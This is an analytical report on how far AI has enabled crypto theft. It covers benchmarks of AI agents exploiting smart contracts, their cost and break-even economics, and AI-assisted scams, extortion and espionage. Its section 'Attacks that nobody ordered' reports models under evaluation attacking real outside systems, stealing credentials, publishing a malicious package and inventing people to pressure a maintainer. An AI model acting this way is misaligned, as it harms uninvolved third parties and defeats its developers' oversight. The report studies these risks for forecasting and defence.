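The Ronin theft came before modern AI, and the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* includes an earlier theft of similar size, $530 million from the Japanese exchange Coincheck in 2018. TRM Labs finds that a few attacks have produced most of the money in most years since 2017, and that North Korea's share of losses was already rising between 2022 and 2024. The growing amount of money in crypto could have kept that trend going without AI. TRM Labs says its analysts have only "begun to speculate" that the hackers use AI.

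If AI had helped the hackers across all their work, their ordinary thefts should have grown along with the record ones. The table separates each year's largest theft from the rest. The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Chainalysis and the 2026 total comes from TRM Labs, so small differences mean little.

| Year | Total | Largest theft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $306 million | $1.03 billion |
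| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | $560 million |
| 2026 to 30 October | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | $1.04 billion |

Outside the largest theft, revenue in the first ten months of 2026 was about the same as in all of 2024. AI models improved enormously over that period, so this is some evidence against a large, general increase in what the hackers could steal. The evidence is not strong, because a handful of thefts also dominate this remaining revenue, with Drift and KelpDAO alone supplying over half of the 2026 figure. AI may also have mattered only in the largest operations, and one theft like Binance's is too few to tell.

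AI's effect would also depend on whether the hackers are short of skilled people or of ways to turn stolen coins into cash. If they are short of ways to cash out, better laundering software would help them more than better hacking tools.

AI could also raise the return without changing revenue. If the unit in the third row of the invented case used AI to do the same work with 100 people instead of 200, its costs would halve and its return would rise from 1,150% to 2,400%. It would still steal $300 million, so the published totals would not change until the state gave the other 100 people something else to do.

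## How much can AI agents steal from smart contracts in tests, and at what cost?

Records of real thefts show how much attackers took but not how much they spent. Researchers can measure both by letting AI agents attack copies of smart contracts, because the researchers pay for the model and can count how much the agents steal in simulation. These tests cover only code exploits.

### SCONE-bench

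In December 2025 Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test that scores agents in dollars. It consists of 405 contracts that attackers exploited on three blockchains between 2020 and 2025. The cases come from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of past exploits that anyone can rerun.

For each contract, the test software makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. The agent gets the contract's code and balances, some tools, and a million coins of the blockchain's own currency. It has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The attempt succeeds if the agent gains at least 0.1 coin, a threshold that rules out tiny trading profits.

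Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 contracts for a simulated $550.1 million. But people had written about many of these thefts online before the models' training ended, so a model might have remembered the answer. A fairer test uses only contracts that were robbed after training ended. There were 34 of these, according to CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits, discover two zero-days*. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million.

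Opus 4.5 has more recent training data, so only 20 of the thefts were new to it. It exploited 13 of those contracts and took $3.7 million. CyberInsider reports $4.5 million for the same model, probably because it counts thefts from March 2025 onward rather than from June.

These totals aren't profits, because every contract in the set had a flaw, and a real attacker also has to pay to search the many contracts without one.

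### Searching contracts with no known flaw

Xiao and colleagues ran a second experiment on 3 October 2025 to measure profit. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain in the previous six months. They kept those that issued a standard type of token and had trades in September, published code and at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw.

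Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined every contract once, in simulation. Both found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. One contract had a function that was meant only to estimate rewards but credited tokens to whoever used it. Exploiting it would have brought in about $2,500 in October, but nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade against. The other contract let anyone collect fees that belonged to somebody else. Four days after the agents found that flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

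GPT-5's runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The break-even value was therefore:

$1.22 ÷ (2 ÷ 2,849) ≈ $1,738

The average prize was $1,847, which leaves $109 per flaw and an attacker return of about 6%. The whole search made $218.

The break-even value is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes. If flaws turn up at random, the true average number found by such a search could be from about 0.24 to 7.2 (a 95% interval), so the break-even value could be as low as $480 or as high as $14,000.

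The $1.22 also covers only the model, not the engineers who built the agent, the computers that ran the simulations, the fees for real transactions or the cost of laundering. An attacker would need starting money in place of the test's million coins. Flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, can supply much of it for a fee. Sometimes another thief or a rescuer takes the money first. An anonymous volunteer recovered the money at risk in the first contract and returned it to its owners.

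An attacker who learned to skip unpromising contracts would spend less per flaw than the researchers did, because they screened the contracts only crudely.

### How fast could the break-even value fall?

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Xiao and colleagues found that each new generation of Claude models, released about every two months, needed on average 22% fewer tokens per successful exploit than the one before. If the cost of a run fell at that rate and nothing else changed, the break-even value after *t* months would be $1,738 × 0.78^(*t*/2).

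Other costs would soon matter more than the cost of the model. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, allowed $3 per contract for overheads in a similar calculation. The last column of the table adds that $3 to the model's cost.

| Months after October 2025 | Model cost per contract | Break-even value, model cost only | Break-even value with $3 of overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
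| 0 | $1.22 | $1,738 | $6,010 |
| 6 | $0.58 | $825 | $5,100 |
| 12 | $0.27 | $391 | $4,660 |
| 24 | $0.06 | $88 | $4,360 |

Overheads would probably also fall for an attacker who scans millions of contracts, so the true figure is likely between those in the last two columns.

The 22% figure may not apply to a real search, because it describes successful exploits of contracts known to be flawed. More than 99.9% of the runs in the live search found nothing, and nobody has shown that failed runs are getting shorter at the same rate. The figure may also be too low. In the same analysis, the median fell 70% overall in about six months, which would bring the break-even value to roughly $520 rather than $825. A higher success rate would also lower the break-even value. For example, an agent that found four flaws instead of two for the same money would halve it.

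### Does a richer contract take more skill to rob?

Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen from a contract depends mainly on how much it holds, not on how complex it is. They compared the losses from 48 contracts that thieves had robbed since January 2025 with several measures of code complexity, including length and number of branches. The correlations were between −0.02 and −0.10, which is practically zero. How long a contract had been running made no clear difference either. One contract lost $9.6 million about two and a half hours after it went live.

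Code complexity is an imperfect measure of how hard an exploit is, since a short program can hide a subtle mistake. Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring difficulty in CyberChainBench, a set of 541 past thefts. They had a model estimate whether a person would need under half an hour (easy), up to two hours (medium) or longer (hard) to write each exploit. GPT-5.5 scored 40% on the easy cases, 51% on the medium ones and 33% on the hard ones, so difficulty lowered its score only in the hardest group, and not by much.

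Both results support the rich-target view, but they come from contracts that thieves had already robbed, so they don't show how many rich contracts have a flaw. The live search could have addressed this, but it covered recently launched tokens, many of which were probably small.

### Two flaws, 92% of the money

Two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 contracts the agents exploited yielded less than $400,000 in total.

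Opus 4.5 took about $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from one contract, FPC. GPT-5 found the same flaw but took only $1.12 million, because it did not target all the pools of money that the flaw exposed. Xiao and colleagues use this example to argue for scoring in dollars, since the two models would tie on a simple count of successes. A thief would care about the difference, but a score that depends so heavily on one contract is a poor measure of progress.

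By one estimate, the amount agents could steal in tests based on the 2025 thefts doubled every 1.3 months over a year, rising 920-fold from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The share of contracts exploited rose 28-fold, from 2% to 56%, so the amount taken per exploited contract rose about 33-fold. The share can't double again because it is already above 50%.

Removing the two largest contracts shows roughly how much the estimate depends on them. Without them, the takings would have risen from $5,000 or less to about $370,000. The doubling time, calculated from only the start and end of the year, goes from 1.2 months to 1.9. Growth would still be very fast, but after another year, forecasts based on the two rates would differ by a factor of about 12.

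### The May 2026 update

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Anthropic models on 12 thefts reported after the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Across models since Opus 4.5, the simulated amount stolen doubled every 0.7 months. The update puts the earlier doubling time at 1.1 months, although the original post now gives 1.3.

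The $35 million can't be compared directly with December's $4.6 million because the new contracts were worth more, averaging $2.9 million for each one exploited, against about $240,000 before. Only models tested on the same contracts can be compared, and outliers again affect the results. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from being the only model to exploit every contract. No other model exploited Makina, and only Opus 4.7 also exploited Truebit. A lead of $35 million over $20 million is about 0.8 of a doubling, so at the estimated doubling rate, success on one or two contracts counts as two or three weeks of progress.

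The charts in both posts show a 90% confidence band around the trend. The researchers calculated it by resampling the models while keeping the contracts fixed, so it reflects only how much the trend depends on which models they tested. It leaves out the uncertainty from which contracts thieves happened to rob that year, which is probably larger.

Huang and colleagues score each agent by the share of the real thief's takings that it reproduces, capped at 100% per case and averaged across 200 cases. They also report the total in dollars for the same cases.

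| Model | Average share of the real takings | Total simulated takings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | $57.4 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | $25.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | $45.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | $44.7 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | $24.2 million |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% | $35.0 million |

GPT-5.5 stole more than twice as much money as GPT-5.4, but its average share was almost the same. GLM-5.1 also stole more than GPT-5.4, even though its average share was much lower. The median theft in the full benchmark was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. A single theft of $513 million made up almost half of the total.

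The share of contracts exploited is the steadier measure, and it also shows rapid progress. Agents went from exploiting 2% of new cases to 56% in a year, and Mythos Preview exploited 12 out of 12 five months later. Because that is a perfect score, this set of 12 can no longer show whether later models are better at finding flaws, only whether they take more money from each contract.

### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

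Gervais and Zhou built an agent called A1 in mid-2025, some months before SCONE-bench appeared. A1 reads a contract's code, writes an exploit, tries it on a copy of the blockchain and uses the result to improve the next attempt, up to five times. They tested it with six models on 36 thefts from 2021 to 2025, running each model twice on each theft. At least one run succeeded for 26 of the 36.

The simulated takings were $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million (92%) came from a single contract, Uranium. Another reason to discount this contract is that the models may have remembered its flaw, so most of the dollar total may rest on recall. To check for memory of past thefts, the researchers removed all the functions from some contracts and asked the models to name the flaw anyway. Three models confidently named Uranium's, including both that had exploited it. The researchers call such results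 suggestive rather than conclusive, and most of the other contracts they checked showed no sign of memory.

The average cost per run ranged from $0.01 to $3.59, depending on the model. The most expensive model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of runs, while the cheapest models succeeded in about 15%.

Gervais and Zhou then asked what happens when attackers and defenders both have such a tool. In their model, each side scans every contract at a cost *c*, a share *ρ* of contracts has a flaw, and each side has an even chance of finding a flaw first. An attacker takes the whole value *V* of the contract. A defender reports the flaw and receives a bounty, a reward that they set at 10% of *V*. The expected profits per scan are:

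attacker: *ρV*/2 − *c*

defender: *ρV*/10 × 1/2 − *c*

If each scan costs $3 (*c*) and one contract in a thousand is flawed, the attacker breaks even at *V* = $6,000 and the defender at $60,000. A $100,000 theft would fund about 33,000 more scans, while the bounty for the same flaw would fund about 3,300.

The $6,000 break-even value is probably too low for the models of the time. It assumes that every scan of a flawed contract finds the flaw and that a scan costs $3, but an average o3-pro run cost $3.59 in the same tests. With that cost and the measured 54% success rate, the attacker's break-even value is about $13,000. The assumed flaw rate of one contract in a thousand looks more reasonable. At a 54% success rate, about 0.05% of scans would find something, and GPT-5's live search later found something in 0.07%.

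A larger problem with the comparison is that it treats defenders as outsiders who hunt for bounties. A contract's owner has more at stake, since a theft could take the whole value and a bounty is only a tenth of it. The owner can check the code before any money arrives, so there is no race against a thief. On the same assumptions, a $3 check is worthwhile for an owner if the contract will hold more than $3,000, half the attacker's threshold. The owner also has to check only one contract instead of a thousand.

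However, owners must be reachable and able to act. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one of their two flawed contracts and couldn't find a way to contact the developers of the other. Flaws are also harder to fix than to exploit. In CyberChainBench, no agent fixed more than about a quarter of the flaws without breaking the contract for ordinary users. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of the 541 contracts, partly because many contracts can't be changed once they are running.

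A 10% bounty may be a generous assumption for outsiders. *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reproduced 85 of 88 past thefts, taking $116.2 million in simulation. It also found 16 new flaws that developers confirmed or fixed, which helped protect $70.6 million. The bounties came to $2,900, or about 0.004% of that sum. A thief might not have been able to take the full $70.6 million, but even a small part of it would far exceed the bounties, and a bounty hunter would struggle to live on $2,900.

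Speed matters to both attackers and defenders. Gervais and Zhou could date the start of the flaw for 19 of the thefts, and half of those flaws had been open for more than 24 days before a thief used them. They report that the chance of success is 86–89% if the search starts immediately and 6–21% if it starts a week late. This comparison overstates the effect of delay, because the first range is only the chance that a run finishes in time, while the second also includes the chance that the agent finds a working exploit. With both chances included in each figure, a week's delay lowers o3-pro's chance of success from 46.5% to 21%, so the defender still loses more than half of the benefit.

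### EVMbench and the dispute over it

OpenAI released EVMbench in February 2026 with the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. The benchmark uses 120 flaws from 40 security audits to test whether agents can find a flaw, repair it, or exploit it on a local blockchain. The best agents found 45.6% of the flaws, repaired 41.5% and exploited 72%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. A model about six months older exploited 31.9%, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*.

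The developers concluded that finding flaws is the main obstacle and that exploiting them is comparatively easy. If so, most of an attacker's costs come from searching for flaws, as the live search by Xiao and colleagues also suggests.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) dispute the EVMBench results. About 36 of the benchmark's 40 audits dated from before August 2025, so the models may have read the answers in training. They collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested had already been released. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade (65%). They then gave five agents six hours to exploit each of the 22 contracts, and all 110 attempts failed.

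They also repeated the original test. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 72% at exploitation, reached at most 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 61%. Most of their results come from single runs, and they used the models through a reseller, which might not have supplied exactly the same versions. Even so, a drop of at least 22 points for the same model on the same tasks suggests that small differences between models' scores on this test mean little.

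OpenZeppelin found a different fault when it checked some of the newer audits in EVMbench. It judged that at least four flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited in practice, so an agent that correctly ignored them would lose marks. OpenAI has acknowledged that the benchmark doesn't capture the full difficulty of real-world security, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*.

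The hardest result to explain is the 110 failures, since Xiao and colleagues' agents had exploited 19 of 34 contracts that were also new to them. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the failures. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, all 110 would fail about once in 280 times. The agents also failed on six thefts whose flaws were so obvious that all or nearly all of the agents had found them.

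The differences in set-up are a better explanation:

| Test | Contracts | What the agents had to work with | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, new thefts | 34 | Code, balances, trading tools and a million coins | Best of eight, three models combined | 19 exploited |
| Xiao and colleagues, live search | 2,849 | Much the same | One per model | 2 exploited |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 | Much the same | Best of eight | 12 exploited |
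| Gervais and Zhou | 36 | Code, trading tools and large balances | Two runs of up to five tries, six models combined | 26 exploited |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 | The type of flaw and where it was | Best within 30 minutes | 44% of the real takings |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 | A copy of the blockchain, but no hints | One of up to six hours per agent | None exploited |

Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Many stopped after several failed transactions or could not combine the necessary loans and approvals. SCONE-bench removed much of this work by supplying the money and a tool that finds the best way to trade one coin for another. It also counted the best of eight attempts.

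A criminal with some programming skill could build similar tools, reuse them on every contract and keep trying, so SCONE-bench is probably the better guide to what a prepared attacker can do. Peng and colleagues' result better reflects what someone gets by running a general-purpose agent from early 2026 on a contract without further effort. Models have also improved since then.

CyberChainBench gives the lowest costs, but they are the least like a real attacker's. GPT-5.5 cost only $2.39 a case, or under $500 for all 200, partly because the researchers had told it which function was faulty. Without that help, the best agent identified the flaw in only 37.5% of cases. Opus 4.7's identification rate fell from 36% on older thefts to 21% on those from 2025 onwards, while its exploit score fell only from 45% to 39%. Remembering old incidents therefore seems to help agents mainly with finding flaws,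 which takes up most of a real attacker's budget.

More expensive models did not reliably get better results. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.37 a case, a twelfth as much as Opus 4.7, and stole almost the same amount of money. The researchers switched off the models' safety filters where they could, whereas a criminal would have to get around them or choose a model without them. Losing access to an expensive model is not much of an obstacle if a cheap one does nearly as well.

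## Where have AI-enabled cyber harms appeared first?

From 2024 to 2026, the earliest AI-enabled cyber harms with good evidence fell on scam victims, and then on companies and governments whose data attackers stole. This is not the order we would expect if attackers applied each new ability where it pays best, because harm should then have appeared early at crypto firms. AI agents that can rob smart contracts for a few dollars a try have existed since at least late 2025.

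The table lists the main cases. Evidence of AI use is strong where the people running the model could see what it did, and fair where a victim, investigator or regulator reported AI use. It is weak where analysts inferred AI use from an attack's style or difficulty.

| Date | What happened | Who was hit | Loss | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 onwards | Scams using chatbots and deepfakes (AI-made faces and voices) | Individuals | AI's share of about $35 billion a year is unclear | Fair |
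| 2024 | Criminals sold AI-made identity papers for opening accounts | Exchanges | No figure | Fair |
| 2025 | An attacker used an AI coding agent to steal data and demand ransoms | At least 17 organisations | Some demands above $500,000 | Strong |
| September 2025 | A Chinese state group used AI agents to spy | About 30 organisations, few successfully | Data | Strong |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | Spies, extortionists and activists broke in with AI agents | Governments, drone makers, software firms, an airline | Data | Strong |
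| January to July 2026 | AI models under test attacked real outside systems | Whoever the models could reach | No figure | Strong, but no criminal was involved |
| Early 2026 | Theft from Truebit, an old DeFi project | Smart contract | $26 million | Weak |
| First half of 2026 | Theft through an AI agent at the crypto service Bankr | Crypto service | $216,000 | Fair, but the AI was the victim's |
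| April 2026 | Thefts from Drift and KelpDAO | Trading platform and bridge | $577 million | Weak |
| June 2026 | Theft from Secret Network's bridge | Bridge | $4.67 million | None |
| July 2026 | JadePuffer, ransomware that an AI agent ran | A user of the AI tool Langflow | No figure | Fair |
| August 2026 | Attacks forced Boltz to suspend its service | Small bitcoin swap service | Undisclosed, but customers lost nothing | Fair |
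| October 2026 | Theft from Binance | Exchange | $6.3 billion | Fair for misuse of Binance's AI tools, weak for anything else |

### Scams

TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) grades how far criminals have adopted AI in four types of crypto crime. Each type's score, from 0 to 100, combines how common AI use is, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced it is. Scams are at the highest level, "mature". Hacking (including state-sponsored theft) and ransomware are at the middle level, "emerging", and the drug trade is at the lowest, "horizon". The overall score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in August 2026.

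These grades measure adoption, so a high grade can accompany small losses. AI is also easier to spot in a scam than in a hack. A scam victim may notice the fake face or keep the chat log, while a code exploit leaves a transaction that looks the same whether a person or a model designed it. Where TRM Labs can't measure AI use directly, its experts estimate it. The same experts say AI helped cause the record number of hacks in early 2026, so the hacking grade isn't independent evidence that AI contributed.

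Mentions of AI in scam reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022. Roughly half of that growth comes from victims who asked a chatbot whether they were being cheated. The share of reports in which AI was part of the scam itself grew about 13-fold. By August, reported losses from deepfake scams in 2026 were about 3.6 times the total for all of 2025. TRM Labs also found a 400-fold jump in reported AI-scam losses between the first and second quarters, but it warns that this figure depends heavily on a single large report.

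Chainalysis estimates that scams using AI take in $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for other scams, according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026). Chainalysis calls the AI scams 4.5 times as profitable, but that ratio matches the scams' revenues, before subtracting costs. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because operations that were already large may be more likely to buy AI tools.

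Scams fit the long-tail view well. One operator can now hold hundreds of conversations with victims at once, which used to take a team. Ryan Kirkley, who runs the crypto company Global Settlement Network, says in The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) that hacking a person worth $20,000 used to be too much work, but an AI agent can go after everyone.

### Extortion and espionage

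In 2025 Anthropic found that an attacker had stolen data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to release it, using Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, to run nearly all of the operation. According to TRM Labs, Anthropic also caught someone selling ready-made ransomware for $400 to $1,200 to buyers who could not have written it themselves.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had been discovered two months earlier. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Smith (2025) reports that the company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI.

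Within a year, much weaker attackers were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used AI agents to search for victims, break in and steal data. The attackers ranged from Russian spies to a lone French-speaking activist, who took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. Some were probably affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a business-software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another used Claude in a similar attack that reached thousands of customer organisations.

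Crypto plays only a minor part in these cases. One extortionist used a stolen key to a victim's AI account to probe a blockchain identity service, and a Russian-speaking group used bots to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. Much of the stolen material was personal data, login details and drone designs, which have financial or intelligence value but aren't recorded on a public ledger.

This evidence is also biased, because Anthropic can see only how people use Claude and picks notable cases to publish. A thief who runs a downloadable model on a private computer leaves no such record, and in tests a cheap Chinese model stole almost as much from smart contracts as an expensive American one. The lack of strong evidence for AI in crypto thefts could therefore mean that thieves don't use AI much, or that they use models nobody monitors.

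In early July 2026, the security firm Sysdig disclosed JadePuffer, which it described as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent ran by itself after the initial break-in. The agent stole passwords, moved through the network and encrypted files, but the operation had no reliable way for a victim to pay. TRM Labs notes that total ransom payments were flat or down in 2025, even though the number of ransomware variants rose sharply. In both cases AI made the attack easier without making it easier to collect the money. A thief who exploits a smart contract doesn't need a victim to pay, which is still the best argument for expecting profitable AI attacks in crypto.

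### Secret Network and Boltz

On 10 June 2026 an attacker took $4.67 million from a bridge between two blockchains, Secret Network and Axelar. The contract on the Secret side created tokens without checking that the deposits behind them came from the real Axelar, so the attacker set up a fake blockchain and sent the contract false deposits. Nobody noticed for seven days, until a failed transfer showed that the reserve was empty, according to The Block's *Secret Network’s Axelar bridge drained for $4.67 million in infinite-mint exploit* (2026).

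Secret Network's (2026) detailed account of the theft blames the missing check and the lack of an automatic brake on large withdrawals, and gives no sign that the attacker used AI. A later post, Secret Network's *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* (2026), proposes moving the project's token to another blockchain, partly because AI is making old code cheaper to attack. This warning is general and makes no claim about who or what carried out the June theft.

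The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public database of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* describes the June attackers as having used AI tools. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) treats AI as the cause of the April thefts, although the evidence is an inference from the attackers' methods. The database labels its summaries as AI-generated and not the OECD's official views, but a count of its entries will include more AI-enabled crypto thefts than the victims' own accounts support.

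The evidence is somewhat better for Boltz, which swaps bitcoin between the main blockchain and faster payment networks while customers keep control of their coins. On 3 August 2026 it suspended its service, blaming months of automated, AI-assisted attacks that moved faster than a small team could find and repair flaws (The Defiant's *Bitcoin Bridge Boltz Halts Swaps Indefinitely, Citing AI-Assisted Attacks*). Nine days later Boltz (2026) announced that several attacks had succeeded, that the company had borne all the losses, and that its founders were handing it to new owners.

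Boltz could see the attacks on its own systems, so its account is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But the founders' statement doesn't explain how they distinguished AI from ordinary automated scanning, which has been common for years, and they didn't publish the amount lost. The larger harm was probably the interruption, because several bitcoin wallets relied on Boltz for payments and lost that function overnight. A tally of stolen coins would miss most of the harm, and a forecaster who looked only at high-value targets would have had no reason to watch a five-person company.

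### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026 AI models also broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing them. Anthropic measures Claude's hacking skill with exercises in which it must break into a fictional company and find hidden text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, found in a search of 141,006 test runs, in which its models had reached real systems. The company had begun looking after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In one of Anthropic's tests, the invented target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company in four runs,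 stole credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

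Anthropic (2026) later found another incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. In July it had mostly blamed the faulty set-up, but by September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

Something similar happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, when it deliberately gave models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise. Ten runs included unauthorised actions on the live internet, 19 in total, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The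 maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The models attacked these victims for reasons unrelated to their wealth. One had an unlucky name, one ran a scanner that installed new packages automatically, and one had left a web application badly protected. Money played a part only when Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it needed to open an email account. Forecasters should therefore record these incidents in a separate series, since neither the rich-target view nor the long-tail view predicts anything about them.

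The dates of these incidents also need careful interpretation. The January incident came to light only in August, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The number of known incidents depends largely on how hard developers look for them.

### What caused the surge in small code exploits?

Trackers disagree on whether thefts rose between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. TRM Labs' count more than doubled, while CertiK's was 344 in both periods (Digital Money Box, *H1 2025 Crypto Losses Outpace 2024*, 2025; CertiK, 2026).

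CertiK's total was unchanged between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but code exploits rose by at least about 15% while phishing cases fell. The 2025 total included 132 phishing cases and 34 wallet breaches, which leaves at most 178 code exploits. CertiK counted 204 code exploits in the first half of 2026.

People in the industry disagree about what this means. In May 2026 Manuel Aráoz, the founder of OpenZeppelin, declared all of DeFi unsafe. Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the investment firm Dragonfly, later called the fear a false alarm because monthly losses and the median theft were both shrinking. Those figures are good evidence against a wave of large thefts. But they don't count against the long-tail view that AI is helping thieves find small targets, since that would also lower the median.

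The AI explanation is that models have made it easy to search old code, including many contracts that still hold some money but are not worth a skilled person's time. Newer CertiK figures reported by Cointelegraph fit this explanation. In the first half of 2026, thieves exploited 73 contracts that had been running for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025. If the rate had stayed the same, only about 39 of those 118 thefts would have happened in the first half of 2026. The difference of 34 is far too large to be chance, even allowing for thefts that come in clusters.

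Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) reports that the Truebit thief exploited a flaw that had been in the contract since its launch almost five years earlier. The contract had once held about $140 million, more than five times what the thief took. If skilled people had been searching old contracts thoroughly, someone should have found the flaw when the contract held more money. Security researchers told DL News that AI may have helped the thief, but nobody has confirmed it.

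Two other cases show that this kind of search is possible. In June, security engineer Taylor Hornby used AI to find a critical flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that could have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. Chainalysis identified $36.7 million in thefts from contracts whose owners had never published the source code. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* links such thefts to AI tools that help turn a contract's machine code into readable code.

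There are several other possible explanations. Developers may have deployed more contracts, giving thieves more targets. The stock of year-old contracts also grows as contracts from earlier booms age. Trackers may have become better at finding thefts. Sypalo and Syrotin report that the average time before a hack became public fell from 37.2 hours to 17.7, which suggests that more people are watching. The Secret Network theft went unnoticed for a week even though it emptied a reserve of several million dollars, so trackers could easily have missed smaller thefts in earlier years.

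Copycats are another possibility, since automated programs repeated the attack after the Truebit theft. Old projects may also have lost their defenders. Futureswap, which lost about $1 million in roughly a month, seems to have been abandoned, and Secret Network complained that developers and monitoring tools were leaving its group of blockchains.

These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
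|---|---|
| AI makes searching cheap | Thieves rob a larger share of old contracts each year, through unrelated flaws, and the rise follows the release of better models |
| More contracts | The number of thefts rises, but thieves rob the same share of contracts |
| Better detection | A new search of the 2025 ledgers finds thefts that trackers missed |
| Copycats | Many thefts use the same flaw within days or weeks |
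| Fewer defenders | Thefts rise at abandoned projects and change little at maintained ones |

The age of the exploited code is the most useful figure, but only when exploits of old contracts are measured as a share of the old contracts worth robbing. Suppose 1,000 year-old contracts held enough money to be worth robbing in 2025, and thieves exploited 45 of them, or 4.5%. At the 2026 pace, thieves would exploit 146 in a year. If there are now 2,000 such contracts, the rate has risen to 7.3%, and growth in the number of targets explains about half of the increase in exploits. The number of targets would need to have more than tripled to explain all of it. Anyone with a full copy of the ledgers could count these contracts.

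A contract's age is also hard to define. The flaw in Secret Network's bridge dates from January 2023, and the contract went into service that March. But the version that the thief attacked had been running only since 5 March 2026, after a routine update. That version was three months old, while the flaw was more than three years old. The age of the flaw is the better measure because it shows how long searchers had overlooked it.

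In July and August 2026, thieves took $116 million in bitcoin from owners of Coldcard devices, which store private keys offline (Grigera Naón (2026), in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*). The Defiant traces the thefts to a 2021 mistake that made the secret phrases protecting the coins guessable. The age of the flaw alone doesn't prove that the thieves used AI, because a patient programmer could have found it without help.

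The best single test would be to run one detection program over the ledgers for both years, group thefts that share a flaw, and compare the theft rates by age of flaw. Because ledgers are permanent, researchers can check years later whether better detection explains a rise in recorded thefts, which is rarely possible for other kinds of crime. If the rate for old, unrelated flaws still rose sharply, the most likely cause would be that searching for flaws had become cheaper. It would still be unclear how much of the searching AI did, since conventional scanning programs have improved too.

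Attacks on ordinary software also rose over the same period, though probably by less. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counts 215 software flaws that attackers were actively using in the first half of 2026, up 34% on a year earlier. It finds that AI mostly added to methods attackers already had. The rise outside crypto makes it a little less likely that a cause specific to crypto, such as more contracts, fully explains the increase in crypto attacks.

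### First by date, by number or by money

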